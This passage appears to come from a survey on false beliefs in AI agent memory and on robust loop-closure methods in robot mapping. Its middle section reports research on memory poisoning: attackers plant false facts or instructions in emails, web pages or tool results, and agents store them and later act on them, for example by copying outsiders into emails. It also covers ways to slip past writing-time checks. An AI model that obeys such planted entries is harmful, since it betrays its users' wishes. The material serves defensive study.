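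The hospital agent may have benefited in this way. The language model approved about 1,780 solutions, but given the agent's accuracy, at most 750 of them can have been right. Although more than half of the added records were therefore wrong, the agent solved more than twice as many tasks as when it stored everything. The driving agent still did worse when it stored only the solutions the model approved than it did with its original records.

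Whether deleting stored records helps depends just as much on the judge. Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor solutions. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check was the judge, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model was.

### Changing the question to test a memory

Worked examples can mislead an agent even if every one of them is correct. Tran and colleagues gave a small Llama model with three billion parameters a memory of six film reviews, in which every positive review carried the tag "[!]". The labels were all right, but the model could wrongly learn that the tag means "positive". The researchers kept the memory fixed and changed the question, for instance to a negative review with the tag or a positive one without it.

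The FAME method checks for false memory before the model answers. It reads the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text, and measures how far the changed question has moved them towards the other answer. The method treats it as a sign of false memory if the answer fails to change when it should, or changes when it should stay the same.

Tran and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of false memory gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. FAME reached 0.92 for reviews that kept the misleading tag, 0.97 for reviews that lost it, 0.87 when the questions switched from film reviews to tweets, and 0.76 when the memory contained an unusual rule that higher version numbers are older. The best alternative in each test scored between 0.65 and 0.79.

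For the misleading tag, one of the simpler alternatives measured only how far the hidden states had moved, and it scored 0.078, far worse than guessing. Small movements signalled false memory in this case, because the answer should have changed and did not. Reversing the scale gives 0.922, exactly FAME's score, so FAME's advantage here amounts to advance knowledge that the answer should change.

To use the method on a real agent, someone therefore has to suspect a particular mistake, write questions that would expose it and know the right response. They also need the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to models usually don't provide. On more realistic tests in mathematics, programming and reasoning, the scores were between 0.72 and 0.86. In these tests, one model had examples that linked "younger" with addition, and it kept adding when the problem required subtraction.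 Retrieving more such examples made the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

### Errors in rewriting

Some systems repeatedly merge and condense their notes. Liu and Zhao followed memories through several rounds of this and counted entries with altered timing and entries with altered certainty about whether an event happened, such as a plan recorded as an accomplished fact. When Gemma wrote the entries, the share with altered timing rose from 8% at the first extraction to 70% by round four, and the share with altered certainty rose from 16% to 78%. With Qwen, the shares rose from 7% to 91% and from 12% to 93%, respectively.

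The rise is striking, but repeated rewriting may not explain all of it, because the set of entries, the writing model's settings and the number of cited passages also differed between rounds. Liu and Zhao describe the trend but do not claim to have measured the effect of rewriting.

*KEEPER* follows individual claims through many rewrites of an agent's memory. The agent has one text memory, which a model rewrites at every step using the previous version, the last action and the latest observation. In the run with the kitchen and the empty pot, the false claim about the pot stayed in memory through several rewrites. One update corrected the claim about the room, but a later update made it wrong again.

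The researchers call the survival of such inherited errors *self-consistency bias*. Two successive versions of a memory may agree only because one was copied from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers picked this run after the fact, from a baseline agent with a small model, so it can't show how often such errors occur.

The researchers also tried four additions to the model's training. One made the model's internal representation less sensitive to changes in the old memory, in the hope that errors would fade. It raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks in a simulation of science experiments from 45.2 to 48.6. The researchers measured only how well the agent did its tasks, so it is unknown whether the memory also contained fewer false claims. Counting false claims would not be enough either, since a model can remove errors by forgetting everything.

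### The self-reinforcing loop

A false belief can also keep the agent from discovering the error. Liao and colleagues call this *self-reinforcing error*. In their example, the agent's memory contains the entry "API X failed". The agent reads the entry in the next session, uses another service and completes the task. It never calls API X, so it never sees that API X works. If it also records that avoiding API X went well, its notes contain a second reason to avoid it.

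Liao and colleagues trace the loop to the moment of writing. The observations fitted both a broken service and a temporary limit, but the agent stored only the likelier explanation. A later session has no reason to try an action that would tell the two apart. (Their own method, BeliefMem, stores the rival explanations with probabilities.)

Suppose API X saves ten minutes when it works and a failed call wastes one minute. Calling it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in eleven, even without counting the benefit to later sessions. An agent whose notes put that chance at one in five should therefore try the call, but an agent that treats the note "API X failed" as settled will not.

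The loop mainly protects beliefs that something does *not* work. An agent that wrongly believes API X works will call it and get an error, so it usually corrects that belief. The exception is a failure that nobody notices, as when a calendar service accepted meetings without participants from agents using outdated notes. Over time, false beliefs about what is impossible will probably build up in an agent's notes, while most false beliefs about what is possible will disappear. The beliefs that the rock could not be placed and that Place could not stack blocks fit this pattern, though two examples are not much evidence.

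*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes extreme cases in old logs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a comment after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date, in ALFWorld. It wrote comments in 50 environments, and in 16 of them at least half of the comments after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 comments in these 16 environments named the object the task was about. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, the agent wrote fourteen comments about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation repeated the correct task before every attempt.

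To test whether the comments did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. In two environments, the agent succeeded on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its comments. In each of the other fourteen, it failed all ten attempts. Little can be concluded from these fourteen because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the agent had solved them with its comments.

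An agent may also repeat a mistake for reasons unrelated to its memory. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that restarted a long visual puzzle after a dead end reached exactly the same dead end in 79% of retries. In all 24 summaries they wrote about their failures, the agents blamed execution or missing observations, such as a click that had not registered. They had actually failed because they had used up the free holes, and in 15 of the summaries they instructed the next attempt to resume the failed plan. The summaries did not help the agents escape, but they were hardly the cause of the repetition, since agents without any memory of the first attempt also returned to the dead end, and those with the full history did so at least as often.

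### When the loop breaks by itself

The simplest way for an agent to correct a false belief that something is impossible is to try it again. The island agent corrected its note about the rock this way. It had no deadline and had been told to be curious, which is not true of most working agents. But Agent 7 had the same instruction and still held its false belief about stacking after thirty hours. It could also move blocks by throwing them, so it may have had little reason to try Place again.

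An agent sometimes receives evidence without running an experiment, but it still has to use that evidence. The kitchen agent repeatedly saw the empty pot, and the Reflexion agent read the correct task before every attempt. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether assistants give their memories too much weight, describes assistants that recognise a newer memory but still let the outdated one influence their answer.

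More specific feedback can help. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that found the actions that had had no effect and showed them to the agent before it wrote its comment. The share of comments that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. In one environment, the agent stopped following a search plan left over from a different room layout, found another lamp and solved the task. It had failed there both with no memory and with a prompt that asked for a more structured comment. But overall it solved only three of the 16 environments, one more than with no memory. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object every time without this help and solved two environments.

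A user can also force the test by telling the agent to use API X, but this may not work because, as Liao and colleagues note, agents act unreliably when an instruction conflicts with their notes. If the call succeeds and the agent changes its entry to "API X is operational", the new entry is as unqualified as the old one, and the agent can change it back after the next timeout.

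## False beliefs planted by an attacker

An agent that reads web pages, emails and shared documents can also pick up a false belief that an attacker planted in them. In this attack, called memory poisoning, the attacker usually has no direct access to the memory, so they place text where the agent will read it during ordinary work, and the agent's own memory system stores the claim. A poisoned memory can affect sessions long after the original document is gone, whereas ordinary prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in outside text, works only while that text is in the model's context.

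Many planted entries are claims about the user, such as a favourite brand or a medical condition the user doesn't have. Others are instructions, for example to copy an outsider into certain emails. An instruction counts as a false belief here because the agent remembers it as a wish of the user's, though the user never expressed it.

### The three conditions

A planted entry does harm only if the memory system writes it, a later session retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step separately. The chance of harm from one attempt is

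P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The rates multiply because each one counts only the cases that survived the step before.

The researchers paired documents from fifteen sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories that an attacker might want stored, making 700 pairs. Each attack needed only one document and one memory entry. The wording came from an automated search in which one model proposed versions and another criticised those that failed. In the 500 cases meant to influence conversation, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory 99.8% of the time, Kimi-K2.6 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%. In the 200 cases meant to influence an agent's actions, the figures were 91.5%, 81% and 6.5%.

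For the later steps, the researchers started a new session without the document and made requests, some related to the false memory and some not. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The table covers false memories about conversation.

| Model and request | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, related | 94% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41% |
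| Claude Sonnet 4.6, related | 72% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, related | 100% | 95% | 61.1% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2.6, related | 99% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, related | 92% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5, unrelated | 100% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the calculation is 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 = 0.58. With unrelated requests, the model also stored every false memory, but none had any effect. Ranking models by writing rate can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 stored far more of the false memories than Sonnet 4.6 but was less affected because it more often ignored what it retrieved.

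Agents with tools were easier to steer. When the planted entry was in their context, the six models tested acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. (The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as the retrieval rate, but in its results the retrieval rate for related tasks is 94% to 98%.) The full three-step attack succeeded in 60% to 66% of related tasks for four of the five models with complete figures. The fifth, Sonnet 4.6, had a success rate of 3% because it rarely wrote the entry.

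How often a planted instruction is retrieved depends heavily on how the memory is built. A model that selected which memories to retrieve returned planted instructions for fewer than one in five unrelated agent tasks. A similarity search that always returned the five closest of 40 to 60 entries returned them for at least 98% of such tasks. Some assistants give the model every stored memory, so it always receives the planted ones.

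The writing rate also depends on which part of the system writes the memories. In one version of the experiment, a separate program wrote them after seeing only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so a false claim had to get into the answer first. The writing rate for false memories about conversation fell to 75% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. When Pulipaka and colleagues changed only the model that ran this program, the average rate across six assistants ranged from 24% to 64%.

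### One planted entry over many tasks

Two-session tests don't show what happens as an agent keeps working and rewriting its notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. The attacker acted only once, by adding text to one tool result. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, with the attack text tuned to each memory system.

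| Memory system | What it stores | Runs that stored the entry | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | Layers, with a core that stays in context | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
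| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |

The retrieval column counts all runs, including those that never stored the entry, so multiplying it by the writing rate would count storage failures twice. Graphiti stored the planted text every time but caused the least harm. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the text word for word, but its search returned short facts about relations that did not include the instruction.

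In Letta, tuning the attack raised the share of later tasks affected from 15% to 46%, while the share of runs that stored the entry fell from 99% to 96%. Measuring only storage would therefore have made the stronger attack look weaker. Measuring only the agent's immediate reaction can also understate an attack. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the tuned instruction in 19% of the sessions where it first read it, but in 44% of later tasks.

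In another test, a fuller memory gave some protection. The agents worked on mixed tasks after their memories had taken in about 48 ordinary conversations. Letta stored the planted entry in 96% of runs and retrieved it in 8% of later tasks, but never acted on it. Without the earlier conversations, it had acted on the entry in around 15% of mixed tasks. Memora acted on the entry in only 5% of later tasks, but because each run included many tasks, 45% of runs were affected at least once.

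The planted entry also led to further entries. An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record then supports the instruction. With the tuned attacks, these records appeared in 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted content, depending on the system. Something similar happened without an attacker when the hospital and driving agents copied their own wrong solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the copies had no influence, because the agent adds another record each time it obeys.

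### Eager and cautious memories

How freely an agent writes to and retrieves from memory affects every step of an attack. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and HERMES, two agents running the same model. HERMES writes to memory readily and loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw is more selective about what it stores and searches its memory only when it decides to.

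HERMES stored the planted content in 67% of cases, against 34% for OpenClaw. Once stored, the content shaped a later session in 65% of cases for HERMES, against 17% for OpenClaw. The researchers call this second figure a retrieval rate, but it combines retrieving the entry with acting on it. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES stored the planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but the content shaped a later session about eight times as often, mostly because HERMES was more likely to retrieve and act on what it had stored.

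Each test case contained one piece of planted text (the payload), and a single stored entry was enough. One of the six kinds of attack, though, relied on repeating the claim within the material the agent read. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the two agents differ in many ways besides eagerness. Still, the direction of the result is as expected, because automatic loading puts a planted entry into every session.

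How an agent treats its memories also matters. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five kinds of agent on four models in 16 office scenarios, sending a single malicious email or calendar invitation in each. The agents stored it in about 98% of cases, and after retrieval they acted on it in about 60%. ExpeL was the least affected, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples of past work instead of facts. A standard prompt injection still succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time.

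### What a check at writing time can catch

An obvious defence is to examine each entry before storing it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this against three kinds of attack, using 1,227 cases and ten models, many of them now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest attack plants one openly false record. The second spreads the falsehood over several records that are each harmless on their own, for example that a service has a second server, that this server is faster, and that it has a particular address. The third plants one record that matters only in a particular situation, such as preparing the monthly accounts.

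The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's later answer matched what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Records needed | No defence | Consistency check before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly false record | One | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Harmless-looking fragments | Several | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| Dormant record | One | 76.7% | 27.8% |

The check removed 89% of the harm from openly false records, but only 56% from fragments and 64% from dormant records. It prevented the most harm in absolute terms against dormant records, but more than a quarter of those attacks still worked. Combining defences at writing and retrieval reduced the attack success rates to 3.9% for openly false records, 11.6% for fragments and 14.2% for dormant records, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks.

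Using fragments also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the agent has to retrieve all of them together. Gao and colleagues found that in 39% of those cases, the fragments passed the defences when they were written to memory, but the search did not retrieve the full set. When it did, 84% of the attacks worked. Each record had correctly passed the check, because only the combination was false.

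Some checks look for suspicious wording instead, but a plausible false statement about company policy reads exactly like a true one. Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to spot prompt injection in their emails. It caught 85% of the emails that gave direct orders and 6% of those that politely stated false facts. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried showed a smaller gap, catching 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns and 43% of those without. Retraining another detector on memory attacks raised its detection rate for attacks without recognisable patterns from 18% to 47%.

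A check can use more than wording. OpenClaw stored plausible false facts in 8% of cases, against 65% for HERMES, because it kept fewer facts of that kind, not because it recognised them as attacks.

Torres and colleagues also built a check that scores each candidate entry on seven points, including how trustworthy its source is. With three of the four models, it reduced the share of planted entries that got into memory to 15% on average. The fourth, a small Llama model, handled the complicated form badly and admitted 77%. A second screening at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to 20% with Llama and below 12% with the other three. The agents remained about as useful as before. However, the attackers in this test didn't know about the defence.

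Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it. Pulipaka and colleagues added an optimised warning to the assistant's instructions, which reduced the share of false memories stored to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi-K2.6. When they ran the automated search against the defended assistant, the rates rose to 15% and 65%. Marking the document as untrusted held up better on those two models, at 5% or less, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 67% of the false memories.

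Even a low success rate offers limited protection if the attacker can try again. If each document has a 15% chance of planting an entry, five documents have a 56% chance of planting at least one (1 − 0.85⁵, the same formula as for a robot's false loop closures). This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be if the attacker sends the same text each time. A text that fails once may well fail all five times, but the attacker can vary it.

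### Attempts on deployed assistants

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses in fields that included finance, health and law, and one of the businesses sold security software. Typically, a website offered a button for summarising the page. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, so a single click could create a lasting memory entry.

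Such an entry may be accurate about the company, but it is a false record of what the user wants. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may extend that trust to strangers' comments on it, so one planted entry could make others easier to plant. Microsoft gives no case of this happening.

These figures include all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. Nobody measured how many users had such an entry in memory or received worse advice because of it. The ready-made tools for adding these buttons to a website suggest that attempts will increase.

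Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these rates don't show how often an average attack would succeed. They also checked only whether the live assistants stored the false memories, not whether the assistants later acted on them.

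### How planted errors differ from honest ones

An agent treats a false belief in its memory the same way whoever produced it, but an attacker can choose the belief. An honest error may happen to contradict something else in the notes, so an attacker can pick a subject the notes probably don't cover, such as a new supplier or a procedure the agent has never used. A robot's chi-square test has the same gap where other evidence is missing, but the robot runs into that situation by accident, while an attacker can look for it. In most of these experiments, the attacker could not read the memory and had to guess what it contained.

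Comparing a memory entry with the conversation or document it came from will expose many honest errors, such as the entry that recorded a woman's hope of founding a sports academy as a building project. A planted claim may pass this check because the document does contain it. The check would also have to establish who made the claim.

Experience also may not correct a planted belief the way it corrects an honest mistake. An agent that mistakenly believes something works will usually drop the belief at the first visible failure, but an attacker can choose an instruction that does work. If the agent adds an outsider to an email, the email goes out without an error and the agent records another success. Testing a lesson before storing it would not help much unless the test also checked whether the user wanted the result.

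Attackers also benefit from repetition. When an attacker repeated a claim throughout the material being summarised, HERMES stored it in 85% of cases and OpenClaw in 45%. Summarising models tend to treat repeated claims as important. Honest errors also recur, as when the robot passes the twin corridor every morning, but an attacker can choose how often a claim appears and rephrase it so that one source looks like several.

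Attackers can also word an entry to resemble the requests they expect the agent to receive, which makes a memory search more likely to find it. Honest errors aren't deliberately worded this way, but an error about the agent's daily work will still match its daily requests.

Planted beliefs are easier to block than honest mistakes in one way, because in these experiments the planted claim had to come from outside, such as through an email or a web page. An agent can make an honest mistake using entirely trustworthy records. A memory that stored nothing from outside documents would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, but it would not have prevented Agent 7's belief that Place could not stack blocks. It would also have lost every changed deadline and new address that a colleague sent by email.

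## Links that can be switched off after they are accepted

Every entry check lets through some false beliefs, whether from honest mistakes or from an attacker. A second defence is to reduce the influence of an entry already in memory. Sünderhauf and Protzel built this into a robot's back end in 2012. Their *switchable constraints* give each loop closure a *switch variable*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the link counts. The back end estimates these numbers together with the map.

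### The three terms of the objective

In the notation of the least-squares objective, the back end now minimises

Σ *e*ᵢᵀ Ωᵢ *e*ᵢ + Σ *s*ᵢⱼ² *e*ᵢⱼᵀ Ωᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ + Σ (1 − *s*ᵢⱼ)²/Ξᵢⱼ

over all poses and all switches *s*ᵢⱼ. The first sum covers the odometry, and the other two cover the loop closures.

The odometry term is unchanged. Odometry links have no switches, so the back end can't discard them, and the method depends on there being no outliers among them.

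In the second term, the switch multiplies the residual before squaring, so a switch at 0.5 gives the link a quarter of its full weight and a switch at 0 gives it none. Even at 0, the link stays in the problem, so the back end can raise the switch again if the map later changes to fit the link.

The third term is the penalty for switching links off. Without it, as *AEROS* (Ramezani, Mattamala and Fallon, 2021) explains, the back end could reduce the second term to zero by disabling every loop closure, true or false. Switching a link off completely adds a penalty of 1/Ξ, so a smaller Ξ means a larger penalty. Sünderhauf and Protzel could not derive the right value, so they tried a range of values in 720 runs on their simulated city grid. The error was lowest, and nearly constant, for Ξ between 0.3 and 1.5, and they used 1 from then on. A front end could also set Ξ separately for each link,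 with small values for the matches that have the highest confidence.

All switches start at 1, so the back end at first accepts everything the front end proposes. An earlier version passed each switch through an S-shaped curve, but the solver sometimes got stuck on the curve's flat parts. Using the switch's value directly worked better.

### The corridor with a switch

In the ten-step corridor, odometry puts the robot 10 m from the start and a false loop closure puts it back at the start. With Ξ = 1, the best poses for a given switch value *s* have a total cost of

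10²/(*V* + 0.01/*s*²) + (1 − *s*)²

where *V* is the variance of the whole odometry chain, 0.1 for the good odometry and 90 for the bad. The first part is the chi-square value from before, except that the switch has inflated the link's variance from 0.01 to 0.01/*s*².

| Switch | End of corridor, good odometry | Cost | End of corridor, bad odometry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 m | 909 | 0.001 m | 1.11 |
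| 0.5 | 2.9 m | 715 | 0.004 m | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 m | 92 | 0.11 m | 1.91 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 m | 25 | 0.43 m | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 9.99 m | 1.98 | 5.3 m | 1.51 |
| 0 | 10 m | 1.00 | 10 m | 1.00 |

With good odometry, the cost falls over almost the whole range as the link's switch moves from 1 (on) to 0 (off). A solver that starts with the link on and keeps reducing the cost will switch it off and recover the true corridor.

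With bad odometry, the correct map still has a slightly lower objective value than the squashed map, 1.00 against 1.11, but the value rises before it falls on the way from the squashed map to the correct one. Turning the switch halfway down leaves the link with a quarter of its weight, and the odometry is so weak that this is still enough to hold the end of the corridor at the start. The map therefore changes by only a few millimetres, while the penalty increases. A solver that begins with the squashed map and the switch on will stay there.

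A different starting point can lead to a different answer. If the solver starts from the odometry map, the false link's squared error is 10,000, so turning the switch down immediately lowers the total that the solver minimizes. Gauss-Newton, the usual solver, brings the switch to zero in three steps when it adjusts the poses and the switch together.

The correct map's small advantage depends on an arbitrary parameter, Ξ, because the measurements in this corridor are too weak to show which map is right. With Ξ = 0.8, switching the link off would add a penalty of 1.25, and the squashed corridor would have the lowest total penalty. That value of Ξ is well inside the range that worked on the city grid.

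False links that agree with each other are harder to remove, because the back end adds a penalty for each one it drops. Suppose the odometry has a standard deviation of 1 m per step, so that *V* is 10. Keeping a single false link adds about 10 to the total that the back end minimizes, and dropping it adds 1, so the best map drops it. Keeping twenty false links that all put the robot back at the start still adds only about 10, but dropping them adds 20, so the best map keeps them all.

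### A thousand false loop closures

To test the method, Sünderhauf and Protzel took data sets in which every loop closure was correct and added up to 1,000 false ones. They placed them in four ways:

- between two random poses
- between poses that lie near each other
- in groups of twenty, joining twenty successive poses to twenty others somewhere else on the map
- in groups of twenty between nearby stretches

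The groups simulate what happens when a robot drives down a corridor that looks like one it has already mapped and makes the same mistake at every step, as in the office building with twin wings.

The 2,500 trials used four data sets, one of them with two different starting maps. The back end found the right map in all but two trials, even though the Intel data contained as many as 1,000 false loop closures and only 894 true ones. Half of the trials used groups of false links that supported each other, and none of those trials failed. The links in each group contradicted hundreds or thousands of correct ones.

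Both failures came from single false closures at random places, 300 in one trial and 750 in the other. In each trial the back end disabled all but one, and the remaining link distorted the whole map, although small areas kept their shape.

Adding the Huber cost repaired both maps, but it was less dependable than that result suggested. *Switchable Constraints vs. Max-Mixture Models vs. RRR* (Sünderhauf and Protzel, 2013) reports 720 new trials on the city grid, in which the Huber cost lowered the average error only from 1.36 m to 1.21 m and still let some false closures through.

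The added errors were artificial, but the method has also been tested on errors that a front end produced itself. TU Chemnitz's *Robust Factor Graphs for Pose Graph SLAM* describes a test on 66 km of suburban roads with a car-mounted webcam as the only sensor. The place recognition was deliberately simple and produced many false matches. The developers called the resulting map "almost correct".

### The parking garage

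Switchable constraints failed on a fifth data set, recorded in a parking garage with four decks, where they did no better than an ordinary back end. In a typical run, the back end kept a group of false loop closures between the decks, and the map collapsed.

The garage had 4,615 correct loop closures for 1,661 poses, more per pose than any of the other data sets, but almost all of them concerned the layout within a single deck. Only two strands of odometry, along the driveways, joined one deck to the next. A false group could therefore pull a whole deck out of place while distorting very little else, just as the false link could shorten the corridor when the odometry was bad.

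Sünderhauf and Protzel conclude that a back end may need more general knowledge in such places, for instance that floors are level and can't pass through each other. Adding more loop closures within the decks would not have helped.

### Dynamic covariance scaling

A switch for every loop closure adds a great many unknowns. Agarwal, Tipaldi and colleagues showed in *Robust Map Optimization using Dynamic Covariance Scaling* that the solver can do without them. Let χ² be a link's squared error in standard deviations and Φ = 1/Ξ the cost of switching it off. The link then adds

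*s*²χ² + (1 − *s*)²Φ

to the total. For a given map, this is smallest when *s* = Φ/(Φ + χ²), which leaves a cost of Φχ²/(Φ + χ²). However large the error becomes, that cost never exceeds Φ. A switchable link is therefore a robust cost in disguise, one that flattens out for large errors, much like truncated least squares.

*Dynamic covariance scaling* computes the switch directly from the current error, with a slightly more generous formula:

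*s* = min(1, 2Φ/(Φ + χ²))

Each link keeps a fraction *s*² of its weight. With Φ = 1, a link that is off by one standard deviation or less keeps its full weight, one that is off by two keeps 16%, and one that is off by ten keeps 0.04%. The solver updates the map, recalculates every *s* and repeats.

In the corridor with good odometry, this works even if the solver starts from the squashed map. The false link is off by nine standard deviations there, so *s* drops to 0.02 and the corridor returns to 9.9 m in the next round. With bad odometry, the solver has two stable answers. If it starts from the odometry map, *s* is 0.0002 and the link stays off. If it starts from the squashed map, the link fits perfectly, so *s* is 1 and the link stays on.

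Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with up to 5,000 false loop closures, some in groups of ten. It always found the right map on three of five standard data sets. On the largest, a simulated city with 10,000 poses, it began to fail in some trials above 1,500 false closures. It was also faster than switchable constraints, taking 10 seconds instead of 48 on the large city with 1,000 random false closures.

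The method also rejected false closures in the parking garage, where switchable constraints had kept them. Both methods had the same measurements and nearly the same objective function, so missing evidence can't fully explain the earlier failure, and the way the solver searched must have mattered too. Agarwal and colleagues show this difference on only one map, though, and their own method had trouble with another sparsely connected map, the city grid, which has three regions with few links between them. In one failed run with 4,751 false closures, only four kept a switch value above 0.05, but the map was still wrong.

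A further test used maps in which odometry gives less protection. The nodes in these maps include landmarks, such as trees, and the robot measures its position relative to them. The back end treats each pose's odometry links as correct, but any link to a landmark may be false. On two such maps with thousands of correct links, dynamic covariance scaling handled only about 100 false ones.

### Graduated non-convexity

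In *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019) tried to make the result independent of the starting map. Their method starts with an easy version of the problem, whose objective function has no separate low points where the search could get stuck. It then changes that function in small steps until it becomes truncated least squares, starting each search from the map found in the previous step.

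A number μ controls the change. Let *r* be a link's residual in standard deviations and *c*² the squared error at which the final cost becomes flat. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the best map with the present weights, which all start at 1.
2. Give each link a new weight. It is 1 if *r*² is below *c*²μ/(μ + 1), 0 if *r*² is above *c*²(μ + 1)/μ, and (*c*/*r*)√(μ(μ + 1)) − μ in between.
3. Multiply μ by 1.4.

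At first μ is small and the range between keeping and dropping a link is very wide, so the weights only partly favour one or the other. As μ grows, the range narrows around *c*² and each weight approaches a definite keep or drop.

When the corridor has good odometry, *c*² is 3.84 and odometry keeps its full weight, the first map is the squashed one. The method starts with μ = 0.024 and gives the false link a weight of 0.01, which returns the corridor to 9.1 m. The link's squared error is now about 8,300, far above the upper limit of 119, so its weight falls to zero in the second round.

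With bad odometry, the first map already fits every measurement, so the method has nothing to correct and keeps the false link. A better search would not help, because the squashed corridor is the map with the lowest truncated least-squares error. Dynamic covariance scaling can get this case right, but only because it happens to start from the correct map and stop early.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two real data sets, leaving the odometry intact and corrupting a growing share of the loop closures at random. The error of dynamic covariance scaling rose steadily with the share of false closures, even though they reported its results with the best of three settings. Graduated non-convexity was unaffected up to 40% on the Intel data and still acceptable at 70% to 80%. On the other data set, from an MIT laboratory, it tolerated 90%. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best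 map. Random false closures also rarely agree with each other, so the high percentages are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a robot that confuses two corridors in the same way twenty times.

### When a bad starting map disables correct links

A robust method turns down links that disagree with the current map. If the map is wrong, those may be the correct links.

For the robot caught on a kerb, the odometry is wrong and the loop closure is right. If dynamic covariance scaling starts from the odometry map, it sets the true link's switch to 0.0002, the same value it gave the false link in the corridor.

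*Convex Relaxations for Pose Graph Optimization with Outliers* reported simulations in 2018 on small grids of 20 and 50 poses, where odometry links as well as loop closures could be false. Dynamic covariance scaling started from the odometry, as is usual. When that odometry contained a false link, the method "disabled" correct links that did not fit the starting map. The paper's own methods, which need no starting map, did better, but were much less accurate on these grids than on densely connected graphs.

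Agarwal, Tipaldi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Dynamic Covariance Scaling for Robust Map Optimization*. Their method recovered the correct map from a poor starting estimate where standard solvers did not. But that simulated data set contained no false links, so the method only had to correct drift. The 2018 grids violated the assumption that odometry has no outliers.

Severe drift alone can mislead some robust methods. In 2013, Sünderhauf and Protzel simulated a robot that drives round a ring 150 m across, accumulates almost 27 m of odometry error, and then correctly recognises 26 places. Switchable constraints closed the ring. Max-mixtures, a method that selects one of two explanations for each link, rejected all 26 closures, although they supported each other. In *Robust Pose Graph Optimization Using Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wang and Olson describe this as a general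 weakness of robust methods, which tend to get caught in local minima, especially when the starting estimates are poor.

A robot that runs for weeks usually starts from the previous day's map. If that map contains a false loop closure, the new day's true closures may look wrong instead of the false one. Computing the starting map from odometry avoids this, provided the odometry is good enough.

### Later comparisons

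No method has been the most accurate on every dataset. The 2013 study also tested RRR, which groups loop closures by time and removes those that fail consistency tests. On the simulated city grid, switchable constraints had an average error of 1.4 m, compared with 11.6 m for RRR. But RRR was better on two of three real recordings, with 1.6 m against 2.7 m in one and 4.0 m against 9.4 m in the other. Changing Ξ from 1 to 0.1 reduced the 9.4 m error of switchable constraints to 3.1 m, so the parameter matters more in that recording than the 2012 tests on the city grid suggested.

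Ramezani and colleagues replaced the many switches with a single shared number that adapts the shape of the robust loss function to the errors in the data. They report that their method performed about as well as the earlier ones on simulated data and better on real laser scans.

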